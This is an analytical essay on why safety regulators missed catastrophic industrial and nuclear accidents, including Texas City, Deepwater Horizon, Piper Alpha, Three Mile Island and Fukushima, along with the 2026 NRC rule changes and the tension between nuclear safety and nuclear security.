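The Netherlands adopted a version of twin peaks in 2002, with the central bank responsible for prudential supervision. In October 2008 the Dutch government nationalised the Dutch operations of Fortis, one of RBS's partners in the purchase of ABN AMRO, and put €10 billion into ING, another large bank. Britain moved to separate regulators in 2013. The Dutch experience suggests that a separate prudential regulator will discuss banks more often than the FSA's board did, but may still share the prevailing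 view of them.

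## Do low injury rates show that major accidents are under control?

Unlike many bank supervisors, a workplace safety agency has a single goal, but it can still neglect catastrophes if it judges safety by the most common accidents. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguishes two kinds of hazard in an oil refinery. Personal safety hazards cause slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety hazards, such as leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and equipment failures, can cause a fire, an explosion or a toxic release, which can kill many workers and people who live nearby.

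American companies and regulators usually measure personal safety with the recordable injury rate:

rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 hours are roughly a year's work for 100 people. A cut that needs stitches and a death each count as one injury. A leak that hurts nobody isn't counted, even if it nearly caused an explosion.

Suppose a refinery has 400 leaks a year and one leak in 80,000 causes a disaster, so the yearly risk of disaster is 1 in 200. Managers run a campaign about gloves, ladders and driving that halves the number of injuries. Meanwhile they cut maintenance, and leaks rise to 600 a year. The refinery now has its lowest injury rate ever, but the yearly risk of disaster has risen to about 1 in 133.

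### Texas City

Something similar happened at BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005, when operators restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out. At one point the tower held 158 feet of liquid while the control system showed 7.9 feet. The liquid overflowed and shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. Those killed were all contractors working in or near trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the vent system.

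Before the explosion, the refinery's injury rate was a third of the industry average. In July 2004, its managers reported a "best ever" rate to the head of BP's refining business. But leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

The independent Baker panel, chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, reviewed all five of BP's American refineries. It found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. BP did collect some relevant figures, but it either did not understand or did not accept what they implied about the risk of a major accident. The panel noted that other companies relied on injury rates in the same way.

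BP had received the same warning beforehand, so this criticism isn't just hindsight. In 2003, after accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, Britain's Health and Safety Executive told the company that it needed separate measures of process safety. In August 2004, the process safety manager at Texas City told the plant's managers that process safety was easy to ignore because accidents were infrequent. That November, managers showed supervisors a slide that read "Texas City is not a safe place to work". The action plan that followed was mostly about obeying work rules.

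BP's bonuses had the effect that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. In 2003 the refinery dropped the completion of process safety tasks from its bonus calculation. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the process safety manager linked the fall to the change in bonuses. Pressure to cut costs also mattered. BP sought to cut the refinery's budget by 25% in 1999, when much of the equipment was already in disrepair, and by another 25% in 2005.

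### How workplace inspectors chose their targets

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) knew that injury rates were a poor guide to the risk of explosions. After an explosion at a Phillips 66 chemical plant in Texas killed 23 people in 1989, OSHA reported to the president that the petrochemical industry had a lower accident rate than the rest of manufacturing. It promised to consider the risk of catastrophe when setting its priorities. In 1992 it issued a process safety standard, which it intended to enforce mainly through planned inspections that could take weeks or months.

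OSHA carried out very few of them. The Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue regulations, counted nine planned federal inspections of this kind between 1995 and March 2005. State agencies carried out another 48. The industries OSHA targeted had about 2,800 sites, so at the combined federal and state rate, each site would have had a planned inspection about once every 500 years.

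| Inspecting body | Planned process safety inspections |
|---|---|
| Federal OSHA (national programme) | None in any refinery from 1995 to March 2005 |
| State agencies | Six in refineries over the same period |
| Contra Costa County, California | Each of 48 hazardous sites every three years, by a staff of five engineers |
| UK Health and Safety Executive | Each of nine refineries every year, for 80 to 150 days |

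OSHA had begun collecting injury data for individual sites in the 1990s, which probably led it to rely more on injury rates when choosing which sites to inspect. A refinery with a third of the average rate was unlikely to attract its attention. OSHA had made one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, under a separate local programme that the national count leaves out. Its other visits followed accidents, complaints or referrals, and in 20 years it collected $77,860 in penalties there. After the explosion, it found 301 wilful violations and fined BP $21 million.

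The board concluded that OSHA's focus on injury rates had reduced its attention to catastrophes. OSHA had known of the danger and had the authority to act, so this is one of the better examples of crowding out. But the agency also lacked expertise. An OSHA official told the board that the country's only fully trained and experienced process safety team had three or four inspectors. OSHA did not hand over the staffing records that would have shown how far other work had kept it from training more inspectors.

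A narrower agency was probably not the remedy. The Health and Safety Executive oversees farms and building sites as well as refineries, but it assigned refineries to specialist teams. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a programme specifically for preventing catastrophic chemical releases, yet it had never carried out a planned audit at Texas City either.

### Deepwater Horizon

BP hired the rig Deepwater Horizon from Transocean to drill the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. By April 2010, the rig had gone seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. Executives from both companies flew out on 20 April, partly to congratulate the crew. That evening the well blew out, and the explosion killed 11 people.

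Several warnings preceded the blowout. In March, oil and gas entered the well, and the crew took about half an hour to notice. Laboratory tests by the contractor Halliburton suggested that the cement meant to seal the well would be unstable. A few hours before the blowout, the crew lowered the pressure inside the well to test whether it was sealed. The pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero, but it rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew accepted an explanation that experts later rejected, and they treated a second reading, from a smaller pipe, as proof that the well was sealed.

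The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who studied the executives' visit, found that they asked about hazards such as slips and falling objects. Several had long experience of drilling and could have asked about the pressure test, which the crew was having trouble with during the tour.

The presidential commission on the spill traced most of the mistakes to poor management at BP, Transocean and Halliburton, and concluded that the problems extended across the industry. Four months earlier, a crew on another Transocean rig had nearly lost control of a North Sea well in similar circumstances, but the Deepwater Horizon crew never received the lesson. Federal rules did not require the pressure test or explain how to interpret it, so inspectors from the Minerals Management Service had no rule on the test to enforce, whatever harm the agency's conflicting duties did.

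In 2011 Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been the safest year in its history, judged by its injury statistics, and paid executives safety bonuses on that basis. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

### Piper Alpha and the safety case

In 1988, on the British North Sea platform Piper Alpha, the day shift removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift did not know this and started the pump. Gas escaped and exploded, and the fire burst large gas pipelines connected to other platforms. The disaster killed 167 people. An inspector from the Department of Energy had visited the month before, but Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, thought the inspection too superficial to be much of a test of safety.

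The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. It moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. From 1992, regulations required each operator to write a safety case. In it, the operator had to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show that it had reduced the risks until further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. Among other things, it had to show that the crew's refuge could be expected to fail less than once in 1,000 years. A platform could not operate until the Executive had accepted its safety case.

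This reform separated safety from the promotion of oil, but it made a regulator with a very broad safety mandate responsible for major hazards. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a required valve is present. In a safety case, the operator must explain what would happen if the valve were missing, which a good injury record cannot show.

No accident on a British platform since Piper Alpha has been nearly as severe, but a few decades without a rare disaster prove little. Leak counts are more informative. The number of serious oil and gas leaks fell over the two decades after the reform, though it jumped from 61 in 2008–09 to 85 the following year. Between 2004 and 2007, the Executive inspected nearly 100 installations and found that some operators had failed to maintain safety-critical equipment properly, even though it had accepted their safety cases.

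The presidential commission reported that, per hour worked, offshore workers died more than four times as often in American waters as in European waters between 2004 and 2009. But most of those deaths came from ordinary accidents, so they are little evidence of how well major hazards were controlled. The commission recommended that the United States adopt something like the safety case. American regulators have since required offshore operators to run safety management systems, but not to submit a safety case that the regulator must accept.

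A safety case can also be wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger because its writers assumed the Nimrod was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who sat on the Baker panel, has argued that asking people to prove a system safe encourages them to look for evidence that it is, and that they should instead look for ways it could fail.

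### When small accidents predict large ones

The belief that a low injury rate protects against disaster comes largely from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody, a ratio that became known as Heinrich's triangle. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports and found a different ratio of one serious injury to 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. Many safety managers concluded that preventing the minor accidents at the bottom of the triangle would also prevent the major ones at the top.

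Studies disagree about whether minor injuries predict deaths. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore examined more than 25,000 American mining sites over 13 years and found that sites with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death later. But in Finnish construction, Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen found that deaths tended to be more common in years with fewer accidents. Linda Bellamy's work on Dutch accidents helps explain the conflict. She found that the ratio of fatal to non-fatal accidents varied greatly between hazards, so a single accident triangle combines hazards with very different ratios. Minor falls can help predict fatal falls without helping to predict explosions.

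Texas City had smaller events that were early signs of the explosion, as near misses can be in aviation. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range of the gauge in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups. The same vent system had been involved in eight earlier incidents, and BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents. These events shared a cause with the disaster, but the injury rate did not include them.

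A falling injury count can also mean that people have stopped reporting injuries. A 2005 plan at Texas City acknowledged that workers were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences. Managers who reward low injury numbers may make underreporting worse.

### Better indicators and weaker rules

Better measures track the equipment and routines that prevent major accidents. Lagging indicators count failures, such as leaks and near misses. Leading indicators show whether protective work is being done, such as timely inspections and completed repairs. The Chemical Safety Board and the Baker panel both recommended using the two together. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard with four levels of indicators: large releases, smaller releases, times a safety system had to activate, and the quality of everyday work such as training and maintenance.

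Tracking leading indicators can easily become a paperwork exercise. At Texas City, staff ticked off startup steps that nobody had completed and certified an outdated procedure as current. Even an accurate indicator is useless if nobody acts on it. In May 2026, a chemical tank failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people. OPB's *Longview chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026) reports that a contractor had found the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months earlier. PBS News' *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026) reports that the Chemical Safety Board was still trying to establish the cause in August.

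The board may not survive. It has fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million, and the White House argues that it duplicates the work of OSHA and the EPA, according to Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. Those agencies mainly look for broken rules, whereas the board can investigate causes that no rule covers, such as fatigue or budget cuts. Safety and Health Magazine's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026) reports that Congress had ignored earlier requests to abolish the board and funded it until 30 September 2026. The Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Request FY 2027* records that the president has again proposed to eliminate its funding. The board was still working in November, when it released a video about valves that workers can close from a safe distance. Bureaucracy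 Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026) notes that its 2024 recommendations to OSHA and the EPA about these valves remained open.

The EPA is proposing to weaken its rules on chemical accidents. It tightened them in 2017, reversed much of that in 2019 and restored many of the requirements in 2024. EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) would remove burdens where no specific data show that the rules reduce accidental releases. But most of the 2017 requirements never took effect, so they could not have produced such data. In August, Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

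The EPA estimates that the changes would save companies about $240 million a year. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* counts 113 deaths and $6.74 billion in property damage at the regulated sites since 2004. That is about $300 million of damage a year, so the rules would have to prevent roughly four-fifths of it to pay for themselves through property alone. The case for them therefore depends on deaths and injuries, and on accidents larger than any in that record. In 2005 BP told the EPA that the worst possible release of hydrogen fluoride from Texas City could seriously harm people up to 25 miles away, and about 550,000 people lived within that distance.

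## Why did nuclear regulators miss severe accidents?

Nuclear regulators required plants to withstand the worst accidents that regulators considered credible, rather than judging reactors by how often workers got hurt. Severe accidents still surprised them at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. The American regulator's only goal was safety, while the Japanese regulator belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power, so comparing the two cases tests whether making safety a regulator's only goal is enough to prevent such surprises.

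### What a design basis leaves out

The design basis is the set of accidents or attacks that the law requires a plant to withstand. A designer starts with a list of initiating events, such as a broken pipe or an earthquake of a certain strength. For each one, she makes pessimistic assumptions about the plant's condition, supposes that one piece of safety equipment also fails, and calculates whether the rest can still cool the fuel and contain the radiation. The list also determines which equipment must meet the strictest quality standards, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*.

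This method gives designers a definite target and inspectors something to check. But it leaves out accidents in which several things go wrong together, even when each failure is fairly common. It also leaves out operators who make matters worse and hazards beyond the assumed limit, so a plant that can survive a six-metre wave may not survive a seven-metre one.

In the early 1970s, American regulators worried most about a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. Such a break could drain the reactor in under a minute, and nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so emergency pumps had to start automatically. Public hearings on whether the pumps would work ran intermittently from January 1972 to July 1973.

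### A warning about small breaks

The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the risk of a severe accident. His team's Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400, came out in final form in October 1975. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants.

In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts follow each initiating event through a branching diagram, asking at every branch whether the next safeguard works. They estimate the chance that a safeguard fails by listing the combinations of broken parts, lost power and human error that would disable it. The yearly frequency of one path to a melted core is

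*f* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × …

where *f* is the frequency of the initiating event and each *p* is the chance that a safeguard fails, given what has already gone wrong. Adding up all such paths gives the total frequency of core melting.

Rasmussen's team estimated that a large pipe break would occur about once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a break half an inch to two inches wide about once in 1,000. Suppose, for illustration, that the safeguards fail in 1 of every 100 breaks of either size. Large breaks would then melt a core once in a million reactor-years and small ones once in 100,000, so perfect protection against large breaks would remove only an eleventh of the combined risk.

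The team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Small breaks and ordinary disturbances, such as the loss of a pump, contributed more to this estimate than large breaks did. But public argument centred on the study's summary, which compared the danger from reactors to that from meteorites. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis recommended wider use of the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. The regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, ten weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island.

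A near miss had already shown how a small break could mislead operators. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. Steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water up into the tank where operators measured the water level. The gauge therefore read high while the reactor was losing water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the fuel was unharmed.

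Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in February 1978 that the same mistake at full power could uncover the fuel. The company did not pass his warning on to the other plants. James Creswell, a federal inspector who had his own concerns about Davis-Besse, spent months trying to interest his superiors before he met two of the regulator's commissioners on 22 March 1979.

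### Three Mile Island

Six days later, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor, another Babcock & Wilcox design. The reactor shut down, but a relief valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators trusted the rising gauge reading and cut back the emergency water, as their colleagues in Ohio had done. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak, and about half the core melted. The containment building held almost all the radiation, and investigators expected little or no effect on public health.

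The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that regulators and industry had studied large breaks so thoroughly that they came to think smaller accidents needed little analysis. A large break happens too fast for people to intervene, so the equipment must respond by itself, whereas a small one may develop over hours and depend on what the operators do. Roger Mattson, a senior official at the regulator, told the commission that his colleagues had thought it cautious to leave operators out of their calculations because they assumed that operators could only help.

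The rules had become so long and complicated that companies and officials put immense effort into following them and began to equate compliance with safety. For example, operator training at the plant met federal standards, but the commission called those standards "shallow", according to Time's *Energy*, a report on the commission's findings. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by congressional auditors, found that the regulator had long known about many of the deficiencies that contributed to the accident but had not considered most of them important.

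That regulator was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress had abolished the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the NRC took over its regulatory work in January 1975. The NRC's only mission was regulation, yet the agency still neglected the kind of accident that happened.

The separation of nuclear regulation from promotion may have been less complete than it looked, since much of the NRC's staff came from the Atomic Energy Commission and Kemeny's investigators thought some of that agency's promotional attitudes had survived. They also found that licensing new plants took attention away from the safety of existing ones. This is some evidence that other work can crowd out safety, but it comes from a narrow safety agency, not a broad regulator. Much of the competition for attention also came from another tail risk, a large pipe break,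 which distracted from less dramatic but more likely accidents.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid. Its emergency generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site and disabled 12 of the 13. Without power for cooling, three reactor cores melted. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

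| Tsunami estimate or event | Height above sea level |
|---|---|
| Assumption in the original 1966 permit application | 3.1 metres |
| Reassessment by the plant's owner in 2002 | 5.7 metres |
| The owner's internal estimate in 2008 | up to 15.7 metres |
| Flooding around the main buildings in 2011 | about 14 to 15 metres |

The ground around the four oldest reactors was 10 metres above sea level. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), based its 2008 calculation on a government panel's view that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the offshore trench, including opposite Fukushima. TEPCO's managers doubted that view and asked a committee of civil engineers to study the method further. They built no new defences in the meantime and did not report the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

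Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The agency also regulated gas, mines and explosives. In 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported that the agency and TEPCO, the plant's operator, had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all power. The commission called the accident man-made and said the regulator lacked expertise, depended on the companies for information and often let them shape the rules. Japanese safety guidance allowed designers to ignore a long loss of power, on the assumption that power would soon return.

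Earthquakes also took priority over tsunamis. Japan tightened its seismic guidelines in 2006, and in 2007 an earthquake damaged another TEPCO plant. Companies and officials concentrated on shaking and put off tsunamis until after the first safety reviews under the new guidelines. As in the United States, focusing on one serious danger delayed work on another.

Two other plants on the same coast, under the same regulator, survived the 2011 tsunami. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and met a wave of about 13 metres, but its owner had built it almost 15 metres above the sea. At Tokai, the owner had recently raised the wall protecting the seawater pumps because the prefecture had published a higher tsunami estimate. The tsunami would have topped the old wall. The new wall was unfinished, and the plant lost one of its three emergency generators but kept the other two. Companies and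 local officials could therefore make better decisions without a new national regulator.

Japan's Supreme Court was less certain that a government order would have prevented the Fukushima accident. In 2022 it ruled that the state was not liable, because a sea wall designed for the 2008 tsunami estimate would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was much larger and came from a different direction. One judge dissented. Waterproof doors or generators on higher ground might have protected the plant even if the wall had failed, but the majority doubted that anyone would have required them at the time.

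### One narrow regulator and one conflicted regulator

| Question | Three Mile Island | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| Did the regulator know of the danger? | Yes, from WASH-1400 and Davis-Besse | Yes in general, but it learned of the 15.7-metre estimate very late |
| Did it have the authority to act? | Yes | Disputed, because the law did not clearly let it impose new standards on old plants |
| Did routine work take the resources? | Partly, through licensing and checks on compliance | Little direct evidence; dependence on industry and the focus on earthquakes mattered more |
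| Would a narrower body have done better? | The regulator was already narrow | Possibly, if it had also been independent and expert |

Whether a regulator is narrow and whether it is independent are separate questions, though critics of Japan's arrangement often conflate them. Moving the Japanese agency out of the ministry would have removed a conflict of interest but would not have given the staff the knowledge to challenge TEPCO's tsunami estimates. The NRC was independent of the companies it regulated and had many more experts, yet it failed to act on a study that its predecessor had commissioned.

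The NRC did learn from its mistakes. Risk studies and incidents at plants led it to require in 1988 that reactors be able to cope with a total loss of alternating-current power, which the original design basis had not covered. Japan had no equivalent requirement in 2011. But the American rule typically required plants to cope for only four or eight hours, and Fukushima lost power for days. Separate security rules after September 2001 also led American plants to add portable equipment.

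### What risk assessment can miss

Probabilistic risk assessment corrected the neglect of small breaks because it made analysts compare accidents by both their frequency and the chance that safeguards would fail. It works less well when failures share a cause. If two generators each fail to start once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts. But most of Fukushima's generators were in basements, and a single flood can ruin two generators in the same basement. Multiplying their individual failure probabilities then gives far too low an estimate of the chance that both will fail.

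Analysts also have to think of a hazard before they can estimate its frequency, and they have few records of the rarest ones. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years and had severe accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. This rate, one accident in about 4,800 reactor-years, is about four times what Rasmussen's team had estimated. The comparison is rough, since the team studied only two American plants and the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl had a very different design, but it is a good reason to trust these assessments more for ranking a plant's weaknesses than for estimating its total risk.

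### The American regulator since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump accused the NRC of the opposite fault, writing in an executive order that it had "tried to insulate Americans from the most remote risks" without proper regard for the costs. The order, the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), makes facilitating nuclear power part of the NRC's mission and sets an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. It also calls for staff cuts, though not necessarily in licensing, and a complete revision of the NRC's rules by 23 November 2026.

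The NRC said in March 2026 that the overhaul of its rules was on schedule (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). By September its chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the work to continue well into 2027 (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 26 February 2027 as the expected date for the main reactor rule.

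That rule, which the NRC proposed in July, would define the design basis partly by frequency. Draft guidance sets these thresholds for initiating events:

| Frequency per reactor per year | Treatment |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Design-basis event, analysed with pessimistic assumptions |
| From 1 in a million up to 1 in 10,000 | Beyond-design-basis event, analysed with realistic assumptions |
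| Below 1 in a million | Not credible, so no analysis unless another rule requires it |

For the two upper categories, applicants would have to use the top of the 95% confidence range for a hazard's frequency, so an uncertain hazard would get stricter treatment than a well-understood one with the same best estimate. A great tsunami struck the coast near Fukushima in 869, and an event that recurs every thousand years or so would fall well within the proposed design basis. But TEPCO's managers disputed whether such a tsunami could happen off Fukushima at all, and a numerical threshold cannot settle that kind of disagreement.

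The thresholds would also apply to the event that starts an accident, not to the whole chain of failures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose this approach because calculating the frequency of whole chains would usually require a full risk assessment, a burden it did not want to add. At Three Mile Island, the initial loss of the pumps was an ordinary event that designers had planned for, but its combination with a stuck valve and a misleading gauge was unexpected.

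In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent expert committee, broadly supports the proposal. It agrees that small reactors have different risks from large ones and that some old requirements are too conservative. But it warns that removing detailed requirements could create new vulnerabilities, and that such broad, rapid changes could contradict each other. It also notes that the existing rules on total power loss came from experience with large water-cooled reactors, so they may not be enough for new designs with other coolants and little operating history.

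In November the NRC issued a rule limiting its advisory committee's reviews to novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman welcomed the change. It should give members more time for unfamiliar dangers, but only if someone recognises which issues are significant, and before 1979 few people at the NRC would have considered a stuck relief valve significant.

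Supporters of reform argue that excessive caution also harms people, because a reactor that never opens may leave a more polluting power plant running. The American Action Forum, a think tank, points out that only two reactors became operational in nearly 40 years under the previous licensing process. The NRC expects its main proposal to save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting.

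Part of the dispute has little to do with severe accidents. The order also criticizes the principle that plants should keep routine radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, told Fortune (2026) that this principle created a "moving target" for regulation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* argues that no dose is completely safe and that the change has no technical basis. Either way, relaxing the principle would not in itself make a meltdown more likely. It might even free NRC staff to work on preventing one, but only if the agency kept them and assigned them that work.

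Critics concerned about severe accidents have a stronger objection to the rule that the NRC finalised in October, which lets applicants support a commercial licence with evidence from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorised. Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026), two groups that oppose nuclear power, said that companies would probably avoid a detailed NRC safety review under the proposed version. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the final rule still requires applicants to show that they meet the NRC's requirements and to identify any differences in design, site or hazards. How much protection this gives depends on the quality of the earlier review, which Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists has reason to doubt. In *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026),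 he objected that the Department of Energy had secretly replaced hundreds of pages of detailed requirements with vaguer standards.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said in September that the president's orders had compromised the NRC's independence, partly because the agency now needs White House approval to change its rules. Nieh rejected this and told Murphy that the NRC would take longer than 18 months to review an application if safety required it. His staff will still face the difficulty that Biber described, because on-time licences are easy to count, while a weakness that a hurried reviewer misses may stay hidden for decades.

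## Did separating nuclear safety from nuclear security weaken either?

Nuclear plants need protection from attackers as well as from earthquakes and broken pipes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international nuclear standards, treats these as different subjects. Safety means preventing accidents and limiting their consequences. Security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. A reactor core could melt because corrosion burst a pipe, which is a safety problem, or because someone bombed the same pipe, which is a security problem.

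Severe accidents and sabotage are both rare but potentially catastrophic. We can therefore use this case to examine whether work on one such risk can crowd out work on another, and what safety and security specialists lose by working separately.

### Why the two fields grew apart

Suppose a plant has ten rooms, and an explosion in any of them would damage the reactor. The operator strengthens nine. If accidental explosions happen at random, only one in ten will now damage the reactor. A saboteur who knows which room was left out will succeed every time, while one who has to guess will succeed one time in ten. Keeping the plans secret is therefore a large part of the protection against sabotage.

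Secrecy is usually bad for safety. The operators at Three Mile Island might have recognised their stuck valve if the manufacturer had passed on the warning from Davis-Besse. The IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), written by its expert group on safety, describes openness as the general rule in safety and confidentiality as the rule in security. Both rules have exceptions. A detailed safety risk assessment, for example, might show a terrorist which equipment to destroy.

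Safety and security also employ different kinds of people. Security staff often come from the army or police, and they depend on the government in ways that safety engineers don't. The government has the intelligence about possible attackers. It usually defines the "design basis threat", the attack that a plant's own defences must withstand, and it sends soldiers or police if an attack is worse than that.

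Governments also had different incentives to cooperate on safety and on security. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe, so every country had an interest in the safety of its neighbours' reactors. An attack on a reactor could do the same, but few governments want foreigners to study how they guard their plants.

### Two treaties and one agency

| | Safety | Security |
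|---|---|---|
| Main treaty | Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) | Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (1980), amended in 2005 |
| In force | 1996 | 1987; the amendment in 2016 |
| Coverage | Civil nuclear power plants on land | At first mainly civil material in international transport; since 2016 also civil facilities and material within each country |
| Review | Each country reports on its plants every three years, and the others question it | Occasional conferences on whether the treaty is still adequate, with no regular review of each country's protection |

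The 2005 amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the convention's members, which took almost 11 years. Even the United States, which had pressed for stronger rules, ratified it only in 2015. The amended treaty still does not cover military material, which makes up more than four-fifths of the world's weapons-usable plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

Sovereignty limits the safety convention as well. Its reviewers mostly see what each government chooses to report, and they cannot order changes. Japan had taken part in the reviews for years before Fukushima. After the accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment with stricter design requirements, but in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

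The IAEA has one department for nuclear safety and security, but it has paid for them differently. Safety has had a firmer place in the regular budget, to which every member must contribute. Security work expanded after September 2001 mainly through a voluntary fund, and the IAEA has also relied on governments to lend and pay for security experts.

Carlson and Tilemann (2026) explain that governments held the regular budget down, at one stage refusing even to compensate for inflation, while demand for the agency's services grew. Some then paid separately for the programmes they considered vital. Canada, for example, recently paid into the security fund for work on small reactors, transport and cyberattacks (Government of Canada, *Grants and Contributions*). Voluntary money can arrive quickly after an attack, but donors choose what to support and can stop giving. The regular budget is not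 secure either. The EU warned that real cuts in the draft budget for 2027 would affect the agency's work.

### Doors, walls and lines of fire

Security measures at a nuclear plant can get in the way of safety. Barriers that delay attackers can also delay firefighters or trap staff who need to escape. During an attack, guards may keep operators from reaching a valve that the operators need to close. Guards may also have to fire from positions where their bullets could hit safety equipment.

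Suppose armed attackers raid a plant once in 10,000 years on average, and new locks would cut their chance of causing a radioactive release from 50% to 10%. The locks would prevent one release in 25,000 years. But the plant also has a serious fire once a century, and the locks would slow firefighters, raising the chance that a fire causes a release from 1% to 2%. That would add one release in 10,000 years. A security manager who considers only raids would install the locks, even though they would cause two and a half times as many releases as they prevent.

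In practice, nobody can estimate the frequency of raids so precisely. There may also be a third option, such as doors that open freely from the inside, but someone has to notice the conflict before looking for one. The IAEA advised plants to put safety and security under one management structure and to hold joint exercises in which a simulated raid leads to a simulated accident.

Many measures improve both safety and security. A thick containment building prevents radiation from escaping and also keeps attackers out. Safety rules require backup equipment in case one set fails, so a saboteur has to destroy several targets instead of one. Safety engineers can also tell guards which rooms matter most, because they have already worked out what happens when the equipment inside fails.

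### The equipment ordered after September 2001

The best example of capacity shared by safety and security began as a security measure. In February 2002 the NRC, which regulates both at American plants, ordered plants to prepare for losing large areas of a site to fire or explosion, as might happen if terrorists crashed an airliner into it. Section B.5.b of the order required plants to be able to keep cooling the reactor and the spent fuel with "readily available" resources.

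*Upgrades to Backup Safety Systems Part of Fukushima Response*, from the industry's lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, notes that nobody could predict exactly which equipment an aircraft would destroy. Planners therefore had to start from the damage rather than from a list of causes, as a design basis does. Whatever caused the damage, workers would need water, electricity and a way to open valves. According to the press report *NISA kept U.S. plans for nuke plant failure to itself*, guidance from 2006 called for portable batteries, compressed air, and training in operating vents and cooling systems by hand.

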